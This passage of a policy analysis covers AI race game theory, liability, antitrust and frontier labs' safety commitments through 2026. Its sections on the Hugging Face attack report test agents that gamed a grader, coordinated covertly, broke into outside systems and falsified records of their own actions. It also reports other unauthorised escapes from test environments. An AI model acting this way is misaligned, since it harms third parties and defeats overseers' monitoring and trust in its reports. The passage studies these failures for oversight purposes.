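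Now let speed carry a penalty f. Being careful pays if 3 > 4 − f against a careful rival and if 1 > 2 − f against a fast one, and both conditions reduce to

f > 1

It doesn't matter who imposes the penalty. If customers who distrust rushed products take away 0.4 and the prospect of lawsuits takes away 0.3, a regulator has to add only a little more than 0.3. Huang must assume that customers and courts already bring the total above 1. Amodei thinks one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, so he must assume only that they fall short for at least one company, which is a much weaker assumption than that most labs are reckless.

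The penalty has to grow with the payoff from being the only fast company. If that payoff were 7 instead of 4, it would take a penalty above 4 to keep a company careful when its rival was careful. A lab that believes it is close to automating its own research may well expect a payoff that large. A regulator that catches only one violation in four also has to make the fine four times as large. This favours Anthropic's revenue-linked penalties over California's fixed cap.

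*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an employee letter from July, is the best-known testimony that the existing penalties are too small. Its 1,171 signatories (more than 1,300 by September) describe every company and every country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberate pacing, but do not request an immediate slowdown or a statute. Two of them, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, are well placed to know about the pressure. But the signatories chose themselves, and they don't say how strong the pressure is.

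Huang replied to Klein that nobody pushes the labs to release untested products. In a sense he is right, but that doesn't support his argument, because both companies in the table choose speed even though nobody forces them to.

The evidence from AI labs' behaviour is mixed on whether competition keeps them from slowing down alone. Axios reports that OpenAI stopped its own model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, so a lab can slow down alone after a bad enough scare. But no lab paused when tens of thousands of people signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month delay. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to the labs' lack of confidence that others would follow. That may be true, but Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have been pointless even if everyone had joined, so the labs' inaction isn't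 clear evidence that competition stopped them.

### When a promise would be enough

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company with the payoffs in the table would instead speed up once its rival slowed down, because it would get 4 rather than 3. Either Anthropic would not actually slow down, or it values being fast alone at less than 3, perhaps because it fears the consequences.

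Suppose that being fast while the rival is careful is worth 2.5. Being careful is then the best reply to a careful rival, though being fast is still the best reply to a fast one. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each company will slow down if it has good evidence that the other is doing so, even without a penalty for being fast. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the employee letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. He would also like the labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. This makes sense in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma, a company that learns its rival is about to slow down can get ahead by staying fast.

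Even in a prisoner's dilemma, companies that keep meeting can sometimes hold each other to a promise. Say each agrees to be careful for as long as the other is. A cheater earns 4 per round until its rival notices, after which both are fast and earn 2. Let δ be the value a company puts on the next round relative to this one, and k the number of rounds before the rival notices. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

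δ^k ≥ 1/2

A company that values next quarter at 90% of this one will keep its promise if its rival would discover cheating within six quarters. If it values next quarter at only 70%, the rival has to discover it within one. Embedded evaluators could shorten the time to discovery, which is a good reason to want them even without a statute. However, promises hold this way only if companies expect to keep competing. A lab that expects its next model to decide the competition permanently has little reason to care what its rivals do afterwards, and recursive self-improvement is the development most likely to create that expectation.

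### The race to the top

Amodei's "race to the top" relies on rewards for careful companies, such as recruits who turn down Anthropic's rivals and tell them why. To add such rewards to the game, let t be the value of the staff and customers who leave a fast company for a careful one. A careful company facing a fast rival now earns 1 + t, and the fast one earns 4 − t. When t is above 1, being careful is the better choice for both. Once both are careful, staff and customers have no reason to move, but the threat that they would leave a fast company keeps both companies careful. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it works in such a scattered way.

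He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and he isn't saying that good companies should rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But recruits and customers can only reward what they can see. They can read a published safety policy but usually can't judge the quality of a containment test, so a company that competes for their admiration may spend too much on the policy and too little on the test. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may also praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits care about.

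Amodei himself raises the harder problem. The pull is strongest when the company setting the example is also the leader, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In the game, Anthropic's success raises both t and the prize that tempts its rivals to hurry. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low to justify a faster race. Amodei answers that the company's record supports the strategy. Nobody has measured the two effects against each other, which would require estimating how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic.

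### What the published race models assume

Game theorists have built more detailed models of AI races. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave each team a level of ability and let it choose a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Choosing more safety slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and the winner's s is the chance that the world avoids disaster. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team is just as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

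Take two teams that know each other's ability, and call the leader's advantage Δ. The follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just over Δ below the leader's, which is worth about s − Δ to it. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e) × s. So it overtakes whenever s is above Δ/e, and the leader can't afford more safety than

s = Δ / e

With an advantage of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the world faces an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5. When the advantage is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe. Amodei's export controls are meant to increase the leader's advantage, though in the model better relations with the follower would help just as much.

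In the model, danger also rises as teams learn more about each other's abilities, because a team that discovers its rival is close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. This is a problem for advocates of openness. Anthropic published its loss curve to help the labs agree on limits, but the curve gives rivals this kind of information. An embedded evaluator's report on a lab's safety practices can show rivals whether the lab is keeping its promises without revealing how far ahead it is.

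These gloomy results depend on the assumptions that one winner takes everything and that safety always slows a team down. Huang disputes the second assumption, and it is false for safety work that also improves the product. The first hasn't held so far either, since several frontier labs sell competing models and none has driven out the others.

*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, simulates a race for AI supremacy in which developers can follow safety precautions or skip them. Those who skip them move faster but risk a setback or a reprimand. When supremacy could be achieved soon, developers who ignored safety tended to win, which harmed society. But private and public interests clashed only at some levels of risk. When supremacy was far off, society would have gained from more risk-taking under some conditions, and a safety rule would then have done harm. This supports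 Huang's caution about regulating everything early. It also means that two people can use the same model and reach opposite conclusions about law if one expects self-improving AI in two years and the other in thirty.

### What liability can and cannot do

Huang would rely on courts to impose much of the penalty. The standard analysis is Harvard economist Steven Shavell's 1984 comparison of liability with safety regulation. He argued that liability works better when companies know more about their own risks than officials do, and that it costs less to run because courts act only after an accident. Regulation works better when the company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims might never manage to sue.

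The labs know far more about their models than any agency does, which supports Huang's position. But they may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, which supports Amodei's. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court might order. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could cause $10 trillion in harm. It can lose at most what it has, so it faces only a tenth of the cost. A safety measure that lowered the chance of this disaster by one percentage point would be worth $100 billion to society (1% of $10 trillion) but only $10 billion to the company (1% of $1 trillion). If the measure cost $40 billion, it would be worthwhile for society but not for the company's shareholders. If victims had only an even chance of winning in court, the measure would be worth $5 billion to the company.

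For a disaster this large, 0.4 and 0.3 also can't simply be added. Customers and courts can each punish a company for a modest failure, and those penalties add up. But once customers have left and the company is bankrupt, courts can't take the same trillion again. For the worst outcomes, market discipline and liability together can take only what the company is worth.

Huang has also mentioned criminal liability, which doesn't depend on how much money a defendant has. It could deter executives from releasing something they know to be dangerous. It does much less to prevent honest mistakes, because a prosecutor usually has to show that the defendant knew about the danger or recklessly ignored it, and poor tests might leave an executive unaware of it.

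Some lawyers would reform liability instead of replacing it. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed compulsory insurance and extra damages for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Suppose one in a thousand incidents of some kind would end in the $10 trillion disaster, leaving $9 trillion in damages that nobody could collect. A court could then add $9 billion to the damages in each small case, while the company could still pay. The Hugging Face attack would be an obvious candidate for these extra damages. But a jury would have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe, and that would be hard without an accident record, just as it is hard to time a new law without one.

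Amodei, like Anthropic's framework, would keep liability alongside regulation. In passages that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says that companies should pay for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". Shavell also found that a legislature can usually do best by combining the two, with a regulatory standard somewhat lower than it would need without liability. The standard can be lower because the threat of damages pushes companies to exceed it when they can do so cheaply. They would have no reason to exceed it if compliance protected them from lawsuits.

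Under negligence, a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. When companies can't pay for all the harm they cause, this can give them a stronger incentive to be careful than strict liability, under which they pay whether or not they were careful. Suppose the safety measure cuts the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%, and a disaster would cost the company its entire $1 trillion in assets. Under strict liability, the measure cuts the company's expected loss from $20 billion to $10 billion. Under negligence, it cuts the expected loss from $20 billion to zero, because a careful company owes nothing. That doubles the incentive, though $20 billion is still far less than $100 billion.

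The drawback of negligence liability is that it may not slow companies down. Shavell showed in 1980 that negligence gives people a reason to be careful each time they do something risky, but no reason to do it less often. A driver who always drives carefully owes nothing for accidents, however many miles he drives. Similarly, a lab that takes reasonable care with every model owes nothing for any harm that still results, so it has no legal reason to build fewer models or build them more slowly. Unless a court decides that a rushed release was itself careless, the liability rule Amodei prefers does nothing about pace, which he most wants to change. This is a stronger argument for a statute than his general remark that liability isn't enough.

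### Why the labs can't simply agree

If no lab wants to slow down alone, the labs could sign a contract to slow down together, but in the United States that might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning the court won't consider any justification. Agreements to limit output are one of these kinds, and Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that a court could treat a joint pause as such an agreement.

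He illustrates the risk with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the other labs, which stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each lab decides for itself under public pressure, because there is no agreement, but high if the labs sign a contract. A version in which each lab contracts separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.

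Commitment, notification, verification and consequences for cheating make a pause hold, but they would also prove a conspiracy. Economists have long used repeated games like the one above to explain how cartels keep their members from breaking agreements on prices, and the same explanation applies to agreements on release dates.

Arguing that the agreement protects the public may not help. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition endangered public safety, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a closely monitored pause, given the scale of the risks. But companies must also consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who needn't follow Washington's lead. In September 2026 four consumers sued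 Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

Companies can cooperate more easily on safety work that doesn't involve slowing down. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, though only models already on the market. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over antitrust waivers suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that one federal statute already applies the rule of reason to joint research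 ventures and limits damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could amend it to allow pauses tied to specific dangers, with a time limit and a review. A 2015 law exempts companies that share information about cyber threats, and Congress could write a similar exemption for AI. The antitrust agencies could also issue new guidance on collaboration between competitors to replace the guidelines they withdrew in December 2024, and they opened an inquiry on the subject in February 2026. The market-oriented Mercatus Center told the agencies that collaboration on AI can strengthen competition, and that the test should be whether it hurts consumers, for example by restricting output. Joint testing easily meets that standard, but a joint slowdown probably doesn't.

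The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, rather than just guidance, so that they can slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse and proposes another way to structure safety talks.

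Dina reports that Huang also objected to antitrust waivers and to any relief from product liability. His liability objection doesn't apply to Amodei, who opposes weakening liability. Huang is right about antitrust law. A lab that thinks its model is unsafe can hold it back today without anyone's permission, because a decision made alone isn't an agreement. But that lab is in the position of the careful company with a fast rival, which earns 1 in the table.

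The same table supports a better argument against a waiver. Two companies that both slow down earn 3 each instead of 2, whether or not their products are dangerous. Makers of a harmless product would also like to agree to spend less on outdoing each other. In his September essay, Amodei recommends coordinated pacing partly because labs could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is true, but a cartel offers its members the same thing. The labs' willingness to slow down together is therefore very weak evidence that the slowdown is for safety, so somebody outside the agreement has to check.

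Felstead, who doesn't want a general exemption either, thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution but is unlikely in the near term. If Congress ordered developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, a company that obeyed would not be conspiring with anyone. Huang could still reject such a law, but only by relying on his other claim, that a lab can stay competitive while being more careful than its rivals.

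## How companies have behaved under their own commitments

Huang thinks a lab can be careful on its own, but in the simplest models of competition it doesn't stay careful for long. Labs have been making public promises since 2023, usually with no penalty for breaking them, so their later behavior is some evidence of how much self-governance can achieve.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden White House. These included testing models before release with outside help, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and telling the public what their models could and couldn't do. Nine more companies had signed by the following summer.

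At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. Each would decide what level of risk it considered intolerable, publish this in a framework, and not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes policies that set conditions for halting development if safeguards are insufficient, but that developers may update as they learn more. A company that reaches its own limit can therefore change the limit instead of stopping.

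Some companies visibly fell short. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before it published a model card, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused it of breaching the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework by three months and released Grok 4 in the meantime. OpenAI's lapse was more serious. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team studying how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and people familiar with the team's work said the team never received close to that share.

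Jennifer Wang and colleagues checked more systematically whether companies had kept the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They wrote a rubric for the eight commitments and scored all 16 signatories on what each had publicly disclosed about its conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

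A zero here means a company published nothing to satisfy the rubric. It may still guard its weights well, and it has some reason to keep the details private. A company can also earn points for a policy it ignores. Several of the later signatories build mainly on other companies' models, so some of the commitments fit them badly. The scores show what outsiders can verify better than they show what companies do. Even so, two years after the first promises, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had said they would do.

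The Seoul promises are harder to score, because a company that writes a weak framework can follow it perfectly. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, therefore graded the frameworks themselves in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It applied 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries to the frameworks of 12 companies. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

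Some of those low marks may be unfair. The researchers wanted companies to state numerically how much risk they would tolerate, and in a field with almost no accident record, such a number could be little more than a guess. But the researchers also found that the companies generally had not said at what level of capability they would pause development. That gap is hard to excuse, because the companies' main promise in Seoul was to stop at a level they chose, and outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept that promise if it never stated the level.

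The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, grades companies more broadly. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts assessed eight developers on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five, including Meta and xAI, got grades in the D range. No company did better than a D on planning for existential risk. The institute wants AI development to slow down and probably marks strictly, so the ranking is more informative than the letter grades. The top three companies are also among those that have published most about their safety work, which again makes it difficult to tell whether they behave better or just disclose more.

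In 2026 attention moved from company documents to how the models behaved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions that METR had documented dozens of cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents clearly violating what their developers or users wanted. These cases can't show whether any company broke a promise, because almost none had promised that its agents would stay inside their test environments.

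This work cannot show how the companies would have behaved without their promises. Most of them tested their models before 2023 and would presumably have continued. The frameworks are the most likely result of the promises, because most of the 12 companies published theirs only after Seoul, many of them close to the February 2025 deadline that governments had set. Most of the leading Western developers published one.

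### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's record complicates both sides' arguments. The company has taken more voluntary steps than its rivals, which supports Huang's position, but it has also withdrawn the most important promise any lab had made, which supports the case for a law.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety measures. In May 2025, the policy led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than before, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. About a week earlier, though, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, excluding theft of model weights by employees with access to the systems that handle them.

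In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The new policy relies on regular public risk reports and a safety roadmap, and it separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

This reasoning about competition is sound, and it is close to Amodei's own case for a statute. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023. A promise to stop is useful only if the company keeps it when stopping would hurt its business, and Anthropic withdrew this one as competition was increasing. Anyone who had relied on the 2023 policy would have been badly misled, such as a legislator who thought a law unnecessary because the leading labs had agreed to stop when things got dangerous.

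In the same month, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. This is the best evidence that the company will sometimes keep its own rules even when doing so loses it business. One possible explanation is that losing a customer reduces a lab's revenue but leaves its position in the race more or less intact, whereas pausing lets rivals get ahead. If so, voluntary rules about how customers may use a model could hold up much better than voluntary rules about how fast to build the next one.

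### What outsiders found at Anthropic

Anthropic had admitted embedded evaluators by the end of November 2026. Amodei said their job includes checking the training process as well as finished models, and reporting incidents. It is too early to know what they will find or how Anthropic will respond to embarrassing findings.

In an earlier outside review, published on 20 October, METR assessed the part of Anthropic's risk report that deals with misalignment, the tendency of a model to pursue aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Claude models was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently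 ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The main reason for METR's agreement gets weaker with each new release, because Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

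Still, Anthropic invited the reviewers, showed them unflattering material and let them publish an unflattering verdict, though no law required it to. For Huang, who supports outside auditors, this is how the system should work. But METR had no power to require better monitoring before Anthropic trained a stronger model.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had forced the decision. The company would also hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research.

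Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or around 6% of the delay, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the eventual training run can use whatever its staff discover in that time. The group estimates that if the 14-day wait stayed in force throughout a period of rapid AI self-improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

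Amodei wants a law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. A critic could call that hypocrisy, but the difference would also be expected if competition limits how far a company will go alone. It shows roughly how far a fairly willing company's voluntary measures fall short of what its own chief executive thinks necessary.

In February Anthropic withdrew a written commitment to pause, and in November it delayed a training run that nothing in writing required it to delay. Both times, its written policy was a poor guide to its conduct. For people outside the company, this is nearly as awkward as a broken promise, because a delay that depends on the current leadership's judgment could end with a change of leadership or mood, or after a bad quarter on the stock market.

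### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, as Anthropic was about to go public, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. They accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment.

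In his essay twelve days later, Amodei defended the "race to the top" and Anthropic's record. He admitted that the company had "made many mistakes" but said it had several times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

Amodei and the signers are partly answering different questions. Amodei argues that the world is safer with Anthropic competing than without it. The signers charge that the company is doing something dangerous, which could be true even if every rival were worse. The Future of Life Institute's grades fit both claims, since Anthropic's C+ was the highest any company received but still not a good grade. METR's review supports the signers a little more, because a company that can't confidently rule out misalignment in its own models has a weak claim to be safe in absolute terms.

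The best support for Amodei would be evidence that Anthropic's example changed what other companies did, and there is some. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators, and several labs published frameworks after Anthropic published its own. But if rivals copy Anthropic's practices, they can presumably also copy the withdrawal of a promise. If Anthropic thinks its example is powerful, it has to accept responsibility for both kinds of influence.

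### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began cybersecurity tests in which tens of thousands of AI agents, running on several models, tried to break into practice targets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release mainly drove the incident that followed. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reconstructed the agents' behaviour in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

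A design error made some of the tests impossible to pass, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave each other messages, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. One agent organised others, sending them hundreds of assignments. Agents sometimes risked failing their own test by taking part in experiments to produce information for the rest.

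Most of this effort went into deceiving the program that marked the tests. By the afternoon of 11 July, it had grown into an attack on Hugging Face that roughly 700 agents joined. News reports said the attack was meant to steal the answers, but METR thinks its main purpose was to find out how the marking worked. The agents were trying to get around a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built.

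METR documents the agents' reasoning as they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway. Some also falsified parts of the records of their own actions. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it.

Nobody was hurt, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal, but the agents reached other companies' computers without permission. They later compromised some of OpenAI's own infrastructure, an episode that METR did not examine. The greater damage may have been to confidence, because hundreds of agents at OpenAI, one of the best-funded labs in the world, spent days coordinating an attack during a test that was supposed to be sealed.

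Warning signs had appeared well before July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) traces the activity leading up to the breach to May, which OpenAI staff disclosed in August at Black Hat, a security conference. The attack died down from 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at once for reasons METR doesn't know. Hugging Face disclosed the incident, and OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible. OpenAI has since begun watching its agents' written reasoning, tools and actions more closely.

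OpenAI could have kept every one of its 2023 commitments on testing models before release, and its agents could still have attacked Hugging Face.

### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI gave the three researchers generous access by the industry's standards. They worked at its offices for six days over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI extended their access twice when they asked for more complete data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It says that, apart from the cases it marks in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

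The terms still favoured OpenAI. The company decided which dates the investigators could cover, and it could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators could not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident or what it planned to fix. There were also so many long transcripts that they had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

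METR's staff write that they knew a harsh report could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Bank examiners and crash investigators don't face this problem, because the companies they examine can't refuse to have them back. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after an air crash, by legislation if companies won't grant it.

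The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and allow deeper investigation of the most serious ones, including the "motives" behind an agent's behaviour. Companies could do this voluntarily, but they would have less reason to the more they had to hide.

### A warning to the industry or a failure of engineering

Amodei thinks the attack shouldn't be treated as one company's failure. He wants every frontier developer to act as if it had happened to them, because similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. Huang told Klein that he saw a failure of containment and alignment engineering.

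These readings are partly compatible, because an engineering failure can also be a warning to everyone who has built a system to the same design. Huang is clearly right about containment. Agents that were supposed to be isolated could communicate, and better isolation would have stopped this particular attack.

Huang's account of alignment fits the evidence less well. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face despite realising that they shouldn't, which one wouldn't expect if they had simply lacked an instruction. Huang could answer that making a model obey its limits is also an engineering problem. It may be, but no lab has solved it so far, and a developer can't solve it just by writing a clearer specification.

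This incident alone would not make Amodei's case, but he has further evidence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic has reported four cases of Claude models getting into outside systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from a test environment, and that Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. Since three labs with different models and staff have had the same kind of failure, carelessness at OpenAI cannot fully explain it.

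One of METR's investigators went further in a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The reasoning behind such a claim is that more capable agents might not leave 70,000 messages for investigators to find. That worry is reasonable, but the July agents' behavior can't confirm it, since they did leave many messages.

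METR's report makes it hard to doubt that current agents can organise in large numbers, attack a real company without being asked, and tamper with the records of what they did. Before July 2026, a sceptic could still doubt this. The incident also proves that a leading lab's containment and monitoring can fail together for several days.

A single attack is very little evidence of how often to expect others. Suppose five frontier labs had run comparable tests for a year and had one attack of this size between them. If such attacks occur independently and at a steady rate, the standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about one attack in 200 years of a lab's work to slightly more than one a year. The calculation also assumes that somebody noticed every attack, which is uncertain because the agents were trying to alter their own records.

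The 700 attackers, about 58% of the agents that used the message board, don't much improve the estimate of how readily such agents misbehave. The agents were copies of a few models, reading and answering the same messages, so they influenced one another and didn't amount to 1,200 separate experiments. Many of them had also been given tasks they couldn't complete honestly. Another batch with solvable tasks might not have attacked at all.

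The damage in July 2026 doesn't show how bad the next incident would be. Amodei's forecast that a comparable swarm could soon take over much of the internet depends on how fast capabilities grow, and Huang's confidence depends on how fast containment improves. Neither rate can be measured from a single incident.

### A voluntary review with unpublished rules

The Trump administration has responded to these risks by asking companies to cooperate. On 2 June 2026, before the attack, the president signed an executive order under which the government set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The framework gives federal agencies priority access to new systems. A White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as a measure to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping America in the lead.

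The government kept the framework confidential. In a letter of 9 September published by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to release it. The groups said they supported safe innovation, but that the rules for reviewing frontier AI "must be public". Their complaint is strong because companies that have joined the framework can read it, while the public can't tell whether the reviewers are looking for the right dangers or what they do when they find one.

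Such a review may also not be entirely voluntary. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a policy essay, complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get government clearance for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. It predicts that officials without a standard will keep saying no. If companies feel that they need the government's approval before a release, they face something like a pre-deployment approval system, without the published criteria or the right of appeal that Anthropic's framework would provide. If they don't feel that, they can ignore an unfavourable review, which leaves everyone else with too little protection. A statute could avoid both problems.

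### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump met the heads of the industry at the White House and signed the Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for all AI). The other signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI (by then part of SpaceX) and Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the original signatories in 2023, did not sign.

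The companies accepted four duties:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from getting into outside systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
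- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This list is better than the one from 2023. It covers training as well as release, so it applies to the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack, and it involves directors, who owe duties to shareholders and can dismiss a chief executive. But *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that companies were already doing some of these things or had already promised to. The list also sets no limit on capabilities and no level of risk at which a company must stop.

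Everyone involved was clear that the accord was self-governance. Trump said that the companies "have to self-police" and called it "morally binding". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies rather than regulating them. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." However, the text says that it may eventually make sense to codify the steps in law. Amodei said on the day that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".

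The September text had no dates. On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and agreed to some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
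| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Dates make a promise easier to check, and reporters will be able to see in January which companies have named an auditor. But the order is odd, because companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have the standards that the auditor will check. Each company also chooses its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet all five deadlines before anyone had audited a single model. The commitment to hold a board meeting is weaker still, because companies only "will aim to" hold it,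 according to the White House wording carried by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

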